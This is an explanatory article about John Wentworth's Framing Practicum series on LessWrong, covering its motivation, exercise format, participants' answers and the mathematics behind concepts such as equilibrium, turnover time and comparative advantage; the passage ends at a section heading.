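# John Wentworth's Framing Practicum: exercises for spotting concepts in real systems

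## What the Framing Practicum is and why Wentworth wrote it

The Framing Practicum is a series of eleven exercise posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. John Wentworth began the series in 2021. Each post explains one concept, such as stable equilibrium or comparative advantage, and then asks readers to come up with three examples that are new to them. Each exercise takes at most half an hour.

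Wentworth (user name johnswentworth) researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host, Daniel Filan, introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Roughly, that means looking for a mathematical account of how a short summary can stand in for a system with many parts. Readers don't need this background to do the practicum, whose examples include marbles in bowls and fruit farms.

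### Frames and triggers

A frame, or "framing tool", is a concept that suggests what to ask about a system, what to approximate and what to ignore. For example, suppose the owner of a desk clears it on Sunday, and by Thursday it is as cluttered as usual. Someone who thinks of the desk as a stable equilibrium, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, can ignore Sunday's tidying because its effect fades. They can look instead at what sets the usual level of clutter, such as how fast paper arrives, how often the owner throws any away, and whether there is a drawer. Separating the influences that matter from those that can be ignored takes no calculation here, and it is most of what someone who wants a clear desk needs.

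On the sequence's main page, *Framing Practicum*, Wentworth writes that much of the value he gets from mathematics comes from tools like this, not from "detailed calculations or elaborate models". He likens using a frame to a trigger-action pattern, a habit of the form "when I notice X, I do Y". With the desk, the trigger is noticing that the clutter keeps returning to the same level, and the action is sorting the influences. Wentworth thinks the trigger is the hard part. Nothing about a messy desk brings the word "equilibrium" to mind, but once someone thinks of it, the questions follow fairly easily.

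So each post has two tasks. The Challenge trains the trigger by having readers find the three new examples, and the Bonus Exercise trains the action by having them apply the frame's questions to those examples. Wentworth asks for new examples so that readers learn to recognise the pattern outside the settings where they first saw it. A student who has met equilibrium only in mechanics may have learned to recognise springs and marbles instead. He hopes practice will help people notice useful frames for "problems where we don't already know the best framing". A textbook exercise can't train this, since the student already knows from the chapter heading which tool to use.

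### Problems we don't understand

Wentworth (2021) makes a longer case for this kind of practice in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, an essay from April of the same year that sorts problems into two groups. The first contains problems people basically understand, such as building bridges, treating infections and launching satellites. These may need many specialists, but money and staff will reliably get them done. The second contains problems people basically don't understand, such as fusion power, cancer, high-temperature superconductors and fluctuations in the value of money, where progress probably needs a new paradigm. Wentworth's main claim is that a person can specialize in the second group as a whole, across fields.

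Wentworth argues that if the existing techniques of plasma physics were enough to build a fusion plant, fusion would already be a solved problem, like building bridges. Whoever finds the new approach will therefore need some advantage from outside the field that plasma specialists lack. This makes knowledge that applies across many fields especially valuable. Abstract algebra and topology have a reputation for generality, but he finds that in practice their insights are usually irrelevant or easy to notice by another route. He prefers probability, dynamical systems, control theory, microeconomics and linear algebra, among others. The practicum uses concepts from these fields, including several kinds of equilibrium, which are standard in dynamical systems, and comparative advantage, which is standard in microeconomics.

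His evidence that noticing is the bottleneck is a card game. In Proset, each card carries dots of various colours, and the player must find a group of cards, at least one, in which every colour appears an even number of times. Three cards marked red-blue, blue-green and red-green would do, since each colour turns up twice. Checking every group quickly becomes hopeless: *n* cards form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which for twenty cards is more than a million. There is a much faster way. Write a table *M* with a column for each card and a row for each colour, and enter 1 where the card has the colour and 0 where it does not. A choice of cards is then a list *x* of ones and zeros, and a winning choice is any *x*, other than all zeros, that satisfies

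*Mx* = 0 (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Linear algebra calls the set of all such *x* the nullspace of *M*, and row reduction, which first-year students learn, finds it with an amount of work that grows far more slowly than the number of groups.

Anyone who knows linear algebra reasonably well can carry out that last step or look it up. Wentworth argues that the slow part is recognising that a game about coloured dots is a nullspace problem. Introductory courses give students a lot of practice in row reduction but much less in spotting linear systems outside the classroom.

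He makes the point more sharply in a reply beneath the essay. A reader had objected that "specialize in things which generalize" doesn't say how deeply to study each thing, when time spent on one subject leaves less for others. Wentworth recommended being lazy. Someone who can reliably recognise when a technique applies can learn the rest when they need it. Only recognition can't be postponed, because without it they won't know when to study the rest. I think this is the best argument for the practicum's format, which spends half an hour on recognising a concept and very little on its mathematics.

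The essay also contains an early version of the Challenge. Wentworth suggests a flashcard question that calls for an application of a technique "qualitatively different from anything you've seen before". He had found this question useful himself. Trying to apply coherence theorems, which are results about consistent preferences, to financial markets led him directly to a later post on subagents. He cautions, however, that apart from coursework he had never made heavy use of exercises. He had built his own skills by keeping ten or twenty unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them, and he designed the exercises to mimic that practice. He thought it "likely" that they would build similar skills faster.

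Commenters questioned other parts of the argument. One pointed out that the two lists of problems also divide by the cost of experiments. Experiments on a fusion plasma or a human body are expensive, and if a field is held back by missing data, a better eye for frames will help only a little. Another, adamShimi, noted that Proset is a well-defined problem that a known technique can solve. The founders of computer science had to ask what a computation is, and recognising an existing technique looks less useful for a question like that. Wentworth agreed that formulating problems is a valuable skill, but replied that working on many poorly understood problems also builds it, because it pushes people to look for subproblems that block several of them at once. He wrote that this kind of search had led him to his work on abstraction. The reply is a good defence of keeping a stock of hard problems,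 but a weaker defence of the practicum, where the post supplies the concept and the reader only has to find places to apply it.

### Alignment and the apprentice

Wentworth does not mention alignment on the sequence's main page. In the April essay, he lists artificial general intelligence among his personal hard problems, alongside aging, factoring large integers and genetically engineering a dragon. He makes the connection explicit in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), where he cites the April essay as the main background. There he describes alignment as a particularly difficult example of a problem nobody understands, especially because it lacks good feedback loops, so a researcher can work for a long time without learning whether an idea was any good. He had also heard that the field now lacked effective researchers more than it lacked funding. Alignment is still only one item on his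 list of hopes, alongside fusion, terraforming and designing organisms from scratch.

The apprentice was Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school, had a doctorate in operations research and had posted on LessWrong asking whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Wentworth had been planning to look for one. He believed that schools and companies mostly select people for skills they already have, and that this works badly when a job calls for many skills at once, because the number of candidates to test grows exponentially with the number of skills. He expected training to scale better, with the effort growing at most in proportion to the number of skills. He also thought that many research skills are hard to put into words and are most easily passed on through daily contact. He planned to start Aysajan on projects outside alignment, which he considered a hard area to practise in.

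One of Aysajan's first exercises resembled those later used in the practicum. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about how degrees of belief should behave, and Aysajan looked for systems other than probabilistic models that satisfy the same assumptions. Wentworth says his daily discussions with Aysajan led to the idea of the practicum. He thanks Sisi, Eli, Adam and "especially Jacob" for testing it and giving feedback before he published the first post. He adapted the rules from LessWrong's Babble Challenges, which ask people to produce ideas freely and weed out the bad ones later.

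In a later reply beneath *The Apprentice Experiment*, Wentworth wrote that he had introduced technical content too early, "especially via framing exercises". He thought practice with prototypical examples, meaning typical concrete cases of an abstract idea, should have come first, because he now believed that skill greatly increases what people get out of technical study. He also thought the wider plan, a loop of practice on hard problems, never properly got going, partly because of the freedom he had given Aysajan to choose problems. These judgments are one mentor's impressions of one apprentice, and Wentworth had said at the outset that he had no particular outcomes to measure and expected success to be obvious. He still included framing among the exercises he used in 2022 at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

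### The posts and their authors

The *Framing Practicum* sequence runs in this order:

1. Stable Equilibrium
2. Bistability
3. Dynamic Equilibrium
4. Timescale Separation
5. Turnover Time
6. Incentive
7. Selection Incentive
8. Comparative Advantage
9. Semistable Equilibrium
10. General Factor
11. Dynamic Programming

Wentworth wrote the opening post, but others contributed to the sequence. DirectedEvolution (2021) published *Framing Practicum: Semistable Equilibrium* on 14 October 2021 under the earlier user name AllAmericanBreakfast, and thanked Wentworth for the concept and for much of the format and language. An earlier conversation between the two had led to the list of suggested exercises in Wentworth's April essay. tailcalled (2022) published *Framing Practicum: General Factor* on 14 February 2022 and also credited Wentworth.

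The common template made it fairly easy for others to contribute, though a reader of *Framing Practicum: Dynamic Programming* found that "incentive" had been left in three places where the text should have had "dynamic programming". The discussion under *Framing Practicum: Comparative Advantage* includes a plan for at least two more posts, on markets, but neither is among the eleven. One would have treated prices as the trade-off ratios that different parts of a system come to share, and the other would have treated a market as a game with very many identical players.

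Wentworth tried to encourage outside contributions with money. In a comment on the semistable post, he awarded DirectedEvolution $40 and called the frame "bizarre", which he meant as praise because he had never thought about anything quite like it. He would have paid $10 more for a better name and a formalization that fitted the examples more cleanly. He would have paid $10 to $20 less for a post that was worse in other ways, provided that doing the exercise still gave him interesting ideas. He expected to make similar awards in the near future to posts that met his "highly subjective quality bar", but did not commit to paying for every one.

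## How one exercise works, from prompt to answer

The first exercise, on stable equilibrium, set the template for the rest of the series. Wentworth starts with a picture, then gives the signs of the concept and the questions it raises. Next comes the Challenge, which has hints and gives readers practice in noticing the concept, followed by the Bonus Exercise, where they practice using it. He ends with a note on motivation, much of which also appears on the *Framing Practicum* page. He expected the whole exercise to take 15 to 30 minutes at most. The post drew 22 answers, some years later.

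### From the marble to the questions

The picture is a marble in a round bowl. At the bottom, it stays there. If someone starts it partway up the side or pushes it, it rolls around for a while and settles at the bottom, unless the push sends it over the rim.

Wentworth gives two signs to look for in other systems. Either the system returns to normal after a disturbance, or it stays suspiciously constant over the long run despite a lot of short-run noise. The second sign is useful for systems that are hard to disturb on purpose, such as a city.

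The useful question is what could move the marble's resting place. Tipping the bowl or bending it out of shape can, but anyone who cares only about the long run can ignore a poke, because the marble settles back where it was. Wentworth also suggests giving the marble a static charge and putting another charged object near the bowl. This moves the resting place without anyone touching the bowl, so the cause of a shift may lie outside the obvious container. He has in mind people who want to change how a system behaves in the long run, or who have seen it change and want to know why.

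### The Challenge and its rules

An answer to the Challenge counts only if it has all three examples. Wentworth recommends saying what the equilibrium is and naming a few pokes the system would recover from, so others can follow the example.

The examples may be useless or even wrong. Wentworth allows this because he thinks people learn very quickly from making mistakes in public. Doing so is frightening, and most of the other rules protect those who take the risk. He upvotes complete answers by default, even if they contain mistakes, and asks others to do the same. He wants commenters to help promising ideas work instead of harshly criticizing weaker ones, and he warns that he will remove unkind comments even if they are valuable. He worries that someone who gets a cold reception will learn not to try again. Participants post their answers inside spoiler tags, which hide the text until a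 reader chooses to see it, so people can think of their own examples first.

The Babble Challenges, from which Wentworth adapted these rules, take their name from *Babble*, an essay that alkjash published in January 2018. Babbling means producing ideas freely, with only a weak check on each one, and pruning means then discarding the bad ones with a stricter check. A writer does both when trying out several words to finish a sentence. alkjash argues that people can improve the two skills separately, and that someone who prunes much better than they babble may end up with nothing to say. To fix this, alkjash suggests relaxing the stricter check for a while.

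In the first challenge in LessWrong's *Babble and Prune* listing, dated 1 October 2020, Bird Concept asked for 50 ways of sending something to the moon in under an hour, and was willing to accept "Bird with spacesuit". Wentworth reached 50 in the second week's challenge. The high target keeps people going after they think they have run out of ideas, but it can also lead them to pad their lists. In *The Trouble With Babbles*, DirectedEvolution (2020) gave five ways of getting a golf ball to the moon that all involved jumping, such as in rocket boots, from a ladder or off a human pyramid. Banning further jumps would have meant pruning, which the exercise was supposed to postpone. In a later round, the organiser disqualified a list that counted letters to China, Russia and NASA as separate ideas.

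Wentworth's version asks for three examples instead of 50, and the hard part is finding ones that are new to the participant. This removes most of the reason to pad the list, although only the participant knows whether an example is new.

Wentworth seems to have had a low opinion of babbling as a general method. In a review beneath *Babble* that is apparently his, he agrees that most human thinking works this way but calls it "a pretty lame algorithm" that people can learn to beat. The practicum's hints suggest one way to do that. They repeat the two signs from earlier in the post, so a stuck reader can start by asking "what goes back to normal after I disturb it?" This is a narrower search than listing systems at random and checking each one.

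### A thermostat, worked through

adamShimi, who had tried the exercise at Wentworth's request before it was published, offered six examples and did the Bonus Exercise for all of them. One was a room with a thermostat.

Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C in winter. They open a window to air the room, the temperature falls to 16, and the thermostat runs the heating until the room is back at 20. That evening a crowd of guests warms the room to 23. The thermostat keeps the heating off, and the room loses heat through its walls until it reaches 20 again. The open window and the guests are both pokes. Someone explaining why the room averages about 20 over the winter can ignore them.

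In the Bonus Exercise, adamShimi noticed that keeping the room colder than the setting is different from keeping it warmer. To keep it colder, someone has to remove heat faster than the heating can supply it, and he suggested exchanging heat with the outside through some sort of heat pump. To keep it warmer, they need an extra source of heat that never stops, because this thermostat can only turn the heating off and let the room cool by itself. Severe cold can also overpower the heating. If the heating can keep the room at most 15 °C warmer than the air outside, then during a long spell at −5 °C the room will settle at 10 °C, even if the thermostat is set higher.

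He left out the easiest change, turning the dial. That is the closest match to tipping the bowl, whereas his own suggestions work against the thermostat without altering its target. Moving the sensor would also shift the equilibrium, because a sensor next to a radiator would switch off the heating while the rest of the room was still cold. These omissions matter when someone uses the frame to find a fault. If the room has been at 17 all month, they should check the dial, the sensor, the boiler and any new draught, and can ignore a window that was open only last Tuesday.

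habryka's example was the number of houses on fire in a metropolitan area, which is usually around zero. A kitchen fire is a poke, since firefighters arrive and put it out. Closing half the fire stations could raise the usual number, and so could a lasting change in the climate. habryka added that a very large fire eventually burns itself out. In that case the number of burning houses returns to zero but the houses don't come back, so whether the city has "recovered" depends on what one chose to count.

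### What participants ran into

DirectedEvolution found the exercise much easier after realising that the person using the frame decides what belongs to the system. At first they picked a theme, such as eating lunch, and tried to fit every detail into it. A full plate becomes an empty one, but possible leftovers and the next day's meal made it hard to say whether anything was stable. Then they put cooking and digestion outside the system, and lunch settled into a simple end state with empty plates and full stomachs. That model suits someone packing a picnic who doesn't want to carry leftovers home. A restaurant owner needs a different boundary, because the kitchen keeps replacing the food that customers eat. DirectedEvolution concluded that it is better to start with the simplest model that gives useful results and add detail later. However, being free to choose the boundary also lets a participant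 make almost any poor example fit by redrawing it.

brummli had trouble with the novelty rule and had to avoid physics and markets entirely to feel that they were finding examples instead of remembering them. They ended up with the free space on a whiteboard, the density of social events in a calendar and the mass of the contents of a room. Wentworth replied that the exercise gets harder the more someone has used the concept in specific contexts, and he counted this in its favour. It does mean that people who know a concept well still have something to practise. But difficulty alone doesn't show that they learn anything from it.

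Daniel Kokotajlo added the constraint that his equilibrium couldn't involve time. He chose the direction of the shortest road from Chicago to New Orleans. The road mostly runs south, and where it bends east or west it soon turns south again. If someone blew a hole in one stretch, the new shortest route would also turn back south. Distance along the road replaces time in the marble example. Wentworth called this a brilliant spin on the exercise, and it is one of the few answers that extend the concept as well as applying it to a new system.

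Other participants' answers overlapped. When one of them offered hair length, Wentworth said that a surprising number of people had independently given hair or beard length, including when he ran the exercise in person. Cedar, another participant, had expected falling objects or temperatures evening out to be the natural choices, and suspected that people choose hair when told to think outside the box. Four of the 22 answers in the thread also include the amount of social contact in the writer's own life, and two include where a car is parked.

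The rules allow this, since they only require an example to be new to the person giving it. But it suggests that many people search their own bodies, homes and habits first. Practising a frame on hair and parking spaces may not make it easier to recall when facing an unfamiliar research problem.

### Practice in rejecting bad fits

The rules probably make posting less frightening, though nobody has tried the exercise with harsher ones. They don't guarantee many answers, since the *Framing Practicum* post on dynamic equilibrium had much the same rules and received six. A clearer drawback is that participants get little practice in saying that a frame doesn't apply. Someone facing a new problem needs this skill too, because a badly chosen frame can lead them to ignore things that matter.

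One participant, Towards_Keeperhood, listed the planets orbiting the sun as an equilibrium, reasoning that a small disturbance still leaves them in elliptical orbits. Another, intrepidadventurer, had the same idea but withdrew it after noticing that a push changes an orbit permanently. The second judgment is right if the equilibrium means a particular orbit, because a nudged planet moves to a slightly different ellipse and doesn't tend to return. Nobody replied to either of them, so the question stayed open.

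habryka's second example, a very heavy rock, has a similar flaw. A rock's weight hardly changes, but staying the same and returning to the same state are different things. One commenter brought this out gently. Mud caked onto the rock will fall off again, but a piece that breaks off won't grow back. The commenter then suggested a car, whose owner washes off the dirt and replaces worn parts, so that its weight recovers in both directions. This is a good correction, and it follows the rule about making ideas work. habryka's third example had a plain factual error, since it credits the liver with removing excess salt, which is mainly the kidneys' job. The replies let that pass.

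The Bonus Exercise can reveal bad fits because it makes people separate lasting influences from temporary ones. Chipping a piece off the rock changes its weight for good, so the frame gives no reason to ignore the chipping. The exercise helped Towards_Keeperhood spot one bad fit but not another. Their second example was that people don't walk naked through the streets, and during the Bonus Exercise they noticed that "not naked" covers so many states that calling it an equilibrium explains little. They also did the exercise for the planets, naming a passing star as something that could change the equilibrium, but didn't see the problem with that example.

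Only four of the 22 answers have a section labelled as the Bonus Exercise, though several others briefly mention a lasting change or two. The exercise also can't show whether an explanation is true, and participants don't have to propose a way to test one. Luk27182 proposed that people's productivity, social lives and fitness all stay level because of how they see themselves, so forcing themselves to work harder for a week only pushes the ball up the side of the bowl. To tip the bowl, they would have to become "someone who reads papers" in small steps. This is a neat use of the frame, but the claim about identity rests on introspection.

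Comments sometimes caught mistakes in an answer. Under the dynamic equilibrium post in the *Framing Practicum*, DirectedEvolution wrote that the body has about 30 billion red blood cells, a little under 0.1% of all its cells, even though they make up most of the cells it replaces. Wentworth said he was confused, since red cells last for months and skin cells turn over at least as fast. DirectedEvolution went back to the papers, found a mistake with units and raised the count to almost 3 trillion, or about 8% of the body's cells. That satisfied Wentworth, but the new count was still far too low. Standard estimates run from 20 to 30 trillion, which is most of the cells in the body, so it is not very surprising that red cells also make up most of the cells replaced. Catching the first mistake took a reader who knew enough to question the claim, and few answers had such a reader.

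The later posts also gave people a reason to revisit their earlier examples. After reading about dynamic equilibrium, Thoroughly Typed decided that two of theirs, open browser tabs and social contact, fitted the new concept better. When readers have two similar frames side by side, it's hard not to ask which one fits, a comparison that a single post can't prompt.

A discussion under one of the Babble Challenges suggests why this matters for harder problems. One participant noted that there are far more than 50 ways to fill in a blank Sudoku grid, but anyone who writes in numbers at random will probably get stuck. Most combinations fail, and it takes further work to see which. The other side argued that the small creative step is the same in easy and hard problems, and that checking is a separate skill. Even if that is right, the Challenge mostly trains the creative step.

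adamShimi found a simple addition that would train some of the checking. In the exercise on timescale separation, which is about processes that run much faster or slower than whatever one cares about, he gave his three examples and then two cases where he thought the frame didn't apply. One was jazz improvisation, which he had earlier offered as a dynamic equilibrium because the notes keep changing while the underlying chords repeat. He now argued that its constancy doesn't come from any process being especially fast or slow. A commenter loved the idea of listing such cases, but the template never asks for them.

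## The eleven concepts and the questions each one prompts

Six of the eleven concepts are about where a system settles and how long it takes to get there. The other five are about rewards, trade-offs, common causes and chains of decisions. For each concept, the table gives the sign that it applies and the main question it prompts, based on the posts in the *Framing Practicum*.

| Concept | Sign | Main question |
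|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | The system goes back to normal after a disturbance | What could change the state it returns to? |
| Bistability | A system that could take any value ends up at one of two | How big a push would switch it? |
| Dynamic equilibrium | The parts keep changing but the overall picture hardly does | At what rates do parts enter and leave each state? |
| Timescale separation | A process runs much faster or slower than whatever matters to the user | Can I treat it as already settled, or as standing still? |
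| Turnover time | Many parts come and go, roughly independently | How long does a typical part last? |
| Semistable equilibrium | A stopping point is also a point of no return | How close is the system to it, and how big are the bumps? |
| Incentive | Some actions bring more of a wanted resource than others | What unintended actions also bring it? |
| Selection incentive | Some criterion decides what gets chosen or survives | What does the criterion favour, whatever anyone intends? |
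| Comparative advantage | There are several goals, and several parts that people can adjust separately | At what ratio can each part trade one goal for another? |
| General factor | Many related things rise and fall together | Does a change reach the common cause or only one effect? |
| Dynamic programming | Each decision in a chain changes the situation for the next | What is the best result available from each later situation? |

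The posts contain almost no algebra. The equations given here are additions that put their descriptions into symbols.

### Where a system settles

The simplest equation for a stable equilibrium, such as the marble in its bowl, is

dx/dt = −k(x − x\*).

Here *x* is the state of the system, *x\** is where it comes to rest, and dx/dt is how fast *x* changes. The further *x* is from *x\**, the faster it returns, and the gap halves every ln 2/*k* units of time (ln 2 is about 0.69). The equation leaves out the marble's rolling back and forth, but it suits a cooling cup of tea. If *k* is 0.05 per minute, the gap halves about every 14 minutes, so tea that starts at 80 °C in a 20 °C room will be at 50 °C after about 14 minutes and 35 °C after about 28. Adding a splash of hot water changes *x*, and the effect fades. Opening a window in winter lowers *x\**, so the tea ends up colder for as long as the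 window stays open.

Wentworth's standard example of bistability is the signal buffer in digital electronics. It turns 1 V into about 0.01 V and 4 V into about 4.99 V, so every voltage ends up close to 0 or 5 V. Without buffers, a 5 V signal would drop to 4 V and then 3 V as it passed through successive gates, until nobody could tell whether it was meant to be high or low.

A hump separates the two stable states, and chemists call its height the activation energy. In computer memory, a bit with a higher hump takes more energy to write but is less likely to be erased by random noise. Anyone trying to explain why a system switched can ignore every push too small to clear the hump.

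One participant applied bistability to the "broken windows" theory that visible disorder encourages crime. If neighbourhoods are bistable, most should have either low or high crime, with few in between. The participant then asked whether this split should appear by city, neighbourhood, block or building. This is a good use of the frame because crime records could disprove the prediction.

In a dynamic equilibrium, the parts of a system keep changing while some overall quantity stays about the same. In a box of air, for example, every molecule keeps moving, but the number in the upper left quadrant stays roughly constant because molecules enter and leave it at equal rates. Wentworth extends the idea to forecasts. His dirty dishes pile up, get washed and pile up again, but he expects about the same number 100 days from now as 101 days from now.

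A participant's example, the size of a company's staff, shows how the rates fix the level. Suppose a firm hires 20 people a year and a tenth of its staff leave each year. Then

dN/dt = a − bN,

with *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.1, and the two flows balance at *N* = *a*/*b* = 200 people. At 150 people only 15 leave each year, so the firm grows. Laying off 50 people therefore won't shrink it permanently unless the owners also change the rate of hiring or leaving. This is the tea equation in another form, with *b* in place of *k*, and the firm makes up half the loss in about seven years.

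### How long settling takes

A piece of iron in the ocean will eventually rust through, but a passing swimmer can treat it as unchanging. When someone pushes a wheelbarrow, the handle compresses slightly, and a wave of pressure runs through the frame to the load and back. The wave dies down within a fraction of a second, so the person pushing can treat the forces as always balanced. Wentworth ignores the rusting because it is too slow to matter, and the pressure wave because it has already finished. A single system can contain both slow and fast processes. The person with the wheelbarrow also settles into a steady walking pace, which takes much longer than the pressure wave takes to die down.

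adamShimi listed jazz improvisation and chess moves as cases where timescale separation doesn't help. In chess, a player's hand moves the piece along a complicated path, but only the square where it lands counts. adamShimi had earlier offered this as an example of bistability. He now argued that the move has a discrete result because players ignore small differences in where a piece stands. No process has to finish to produce that result, so asking about speed isn't useful.

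That is right if the rules alone decide which square counts. But a commenter on the earlier answer said that if a piece overlapped two squares, they would want to push it fully into one. This correction takes time, perhaps a second in an hour-long game, so timescale separation would apply after all.

Turnover time gives a quick estimate of how fast a system settles. Suppose a pulse of radiation damages many of a cell's proteins. The cell constantly breaks down old proteins and makes new ones, so the damaged share should return to normal in about the time a typical protein lasts. The estimate might be off if the cell speeds up replacement or the radiation damaged the machinery for it, but it should still indicate whether recovery will take milliseconds, minutes or months.

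Another participant worked out the figure for Lake Constance, which holds 48 km³ of water and receives about 370 m³ per second. Dividing the volume by the inflow gives 130 million seconds, or about four years. If a pollutant mixed evenly through the lake and no more arrived, roughly 37% of it would remain after four years.

The estimate depends on the parts turning over independently. Wentworth's counterexample is a box of air in which the molecules often collide and push one another along, so pressure can even out long before individual molecules have changed places. In a box a metre long at ordinary pressure, a pressure wave crosses in about three milliseconds, whereas a molecule in still air takes hours to wander from one end to the other. Using the molecule's time to estimate how long the pressure takes to even out would give an answer millions of times too long.

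In earlier writing, Wentworth had applied the same reasoning to aging, which is a better test of these frames than dishes or lakes. The body replaces most kinds of cell within days or months. If the number of one such kind falls over several decades, the cause can't be cells wearing out, because the body would soon replace them. Something must have made the body produce fewer cells or remove more. He concludes that the root cause must be something that itself takes decades to settle.

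A reader asked whether the two rates might be slightly mismatched, as when a repair is never quite perfect. Wentworth replied that the imperfections would then accumulate somewhere, as mutations do in DNA, and that this build-up would be the slow variable to look for. The argument rules out many candidate causes of aging without a new experiment, though it doesn't identify the actual cause.

### The dispute over semistable equilibrium

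DirectedEvolution took semistable equilibrium from a textbook on differential equations and illustrated it with the car race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*. Two drivers speed towards a cliff, and the first to jump out is the chicken. Drivers stop short of the edge, but anyone who goes over it accelerates. The example is a loose fit, since the drivers stop by abandoning cars that keep going. Nemoto, commenting on the *Framing Practicum* post, suggested traffic lights, which work better because cars slow down and stop before a red light but drive away once past it.

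The textbook example of a semistable equilibrium is dx/dt = x². If *x* starts at −1, it rises towards zero more and more slowly, reaching −0.1 after 9 units of time and −0.01 after 99. If it starts just above zero, it moves away, slowly at first and then very fast. So a nudge that is harmless when *x* is far below zero can push it past zero when it is close, and it won't return on its own. DirectedEvolution therefore asks how large the disturbances near the threshold are, whether one of them could bring the system back, and how quickly the system moves away once it has crossed. An intervention could slow the departure without changing the threshold.

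Wentworth already knew the concept from differential equations and thought it should almost never occur in practice. If the parameters change even slightly, he objected, there will be either two equilibria or none. Adding a small constant *e* shows why:

dx/dt = x² + e.

When *e* is above zero, *x* always increases and there is no equilibrium. When *e* is below zero, there is a stable equilibrium at −√|*e*| and an unstable one at +√|*e*|. There is a semistable point only when *e* is exactly zero, which is rare in real systems.

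DirectedEvolution accepted this for fast systems and for anyone who requires a speed of exactly zero. But he replied that the slowing down can take a long time and pushes across the threshold may be rare, so people may often find things at or near the point anyway. The equation supports this reply. With *e* = 0.0001 there is no equilibrium, but *x* still takes about 294 units of time to move from −0.1 to 0.1, so someone who watches for only 20 units would see a system that looks settled. Wentworth is right about the mathematics, and the frame remains useful as an approximation over short enough periods.

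The case with *e* below zero is also useful. Amarko, another commenter, gave the example of a neutron star, which is stable but collapses into a black hole if compressed far enough. The practical question in this case is how close the stable state is to the threshold.

Wentworth's examples included learning a subject and building a business. At first each step is another chance to give up, but past some point people keep investing. DirectedEvolution compared these examples to a ball rolling uphill, which needs a push to start and doesn't reliably stop at the top. That makes them closer to the hump in bistability. Wentworth had noticed a different problem with them, that nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies.

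### Incentives and selection incentives

An incentive needs something that "wants" a resource and can get more of it by acting in one way than in another. The post's main example is the Indian government's guaranteed price for certain crops. When the market price falls below the guaranteed price, government agencies buy any of these crops that meet a minimum quality. Farmers earn nothing extra for exceeding the minimum, so those with good crops mix in small stones or leftovers from earlier years to increase the quantity. The frame is mainly useful for finding such unintended effects before announcing a reward.

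A selection incentive can work even if nobody is trying to get the reward. One participant gave the example of sales jobs, where many recruits sell little and leave. Suppose 50 of 100 recruits believe the product is better than it is. If 30 of them last the year, along with 10 of the other 50, who judge it more accurately, three quarters of the remaining sales staff will be misleading customers, though none has changed their behaviour or told a deliberate lie.

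The difference matters to a manager who wants to fix the problem. If staff exaggerate to earn commission, paying them differently may change what they say. If the staff who stayed are those who were already mistaken about the product, appealing to their honesty will do little, because they think they are being honest. The manager would have to teach them about the product or change who stays. Both processes usually operate at once, and the two posts give no method for measuring how much each contributes.

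### Comparative advantage without trade

In the *Framing Practicum* version of comparative advantage, one company owns several orchards. The Xenia site can grow one more unit of apples by giving up 0.5 units of bananas, or the reverse. At Yuma the ratio is one to one. The company can therefore make this change:

| | Apples | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Xenia grows more apples | +1 | −0.5 |
| Yuma grows fewer apples | −1 | +1 |
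| Company total | 0 | +0.5 |

The company gains half a unit of bananas and loses no apples. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a gain on one goal with no loss on any other. The gain is possible because the sites' ratios differ. A third site, Zion, trades apples for bananas at the same ratio as Xenia, so those two have nothing to gain from swapping these fruits. But one unit of apples trades for three units of coconuts at Xenia and only one at Zion. If Xenia switches one unit of apples to coconuts and Zion switches enough coconuts to grow one more unit of apples, the company gains two units of coconuts. The gains run out when a site has no more of the fruit it is replacing.

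Comparative advantage doesn't require the orchards to bargain or have goals. Wentworth made this point in an earlier essay, *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, where he imagines the dictator of an embargoed group of islands who wants as much construction as possible but has to feed the builders. The dictator should assign banana-growing to the people and islands that give up the least construction per banana. The same reasoning applies to car design. If engineers can reduce noise more cheaply in the engine than in the air conditioner, they can make the car both cheaper and quieter by quietening the engine and letting the air conditioner be a little louder.

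When a reader asked for the general rule, Wentworth explained it using prices. In an efficient system, each product has an implicit price, which reflects what the system gives up to make one more. Suppose the prices are 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 3 for a banana, and someone can use the same effort to produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana. Those outputs are worth 1, 2 and 0.75, so that person should produce oranges. The rule relies on standard economic assumptions, including that each producer's output doesn't depend on what the others do.

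### Does the economics predict anything?

DirectedEvolution tried applying comparative advantage to stem cells, which can become many kinds of cell, and more specialized cells, which can mature into fewer kinds but use fewer resources to do so. They then wondered whether a body is more like a command economy, since signals between cells control so much of what cells do. Wentworth replied that market economies are full of signals too, namely prices. The levels of many hormones similarly reflect how scarce or abundant some resource is, and different organs handle different signals without central direction. He added that cells need no reward of their own for the analogy to hold.

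DirectedEvolution saw how this might help in teaching biology but wanted more from it. The scientists in their lab mostly thought in terms of control systems, and DirectedEvolution suspected that this tradition had lasted because it worked. Nobody answered DirectedEvolution's questions about what economic frames could predict beyond "repackaging known mechanisms into novel language", what experiments they would suggest, and where they would fail.

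This is a serious objection, because a frame that fits everything after the fact doesn't help with a problem nobody understands. DirectedEvolution had made one prediction in the same discussion. If larger markets allow more specialization, larger animals should have a greater variety of cells, even within comparable organs. Biologists could check that, though the prediction depends more on market size than on comparative advantage. Wentworth's version suggests another test. If a hormone works like a price, the tissues that respond to it should all face about the same trade-off between the things it balances. Measuring those trade-offs would be hard, but a large, lasting difference between tissues would be evidence against the analogy.

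A commenter on the earlier essay raised a similar doubt, arguing that people can look at almost anything through almost any lens. Wentworth replied with an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hospital administrator can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. If the administrator pays for the transplant while turning down ten such machines, the hospital saves one life when the same money could have saved thirty. More generally, if no single price per life fits all the administrator's choices, some other way of spending the budget would save more lives. The commenter said they would have called this "weighing my options". That may be fair, but the frame also helps find waste by comparing decisions that different departments made separately. The hospital example answers the objection for budgets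 better than Wentworth's remarks about hormones answer it for cells.

### General factors

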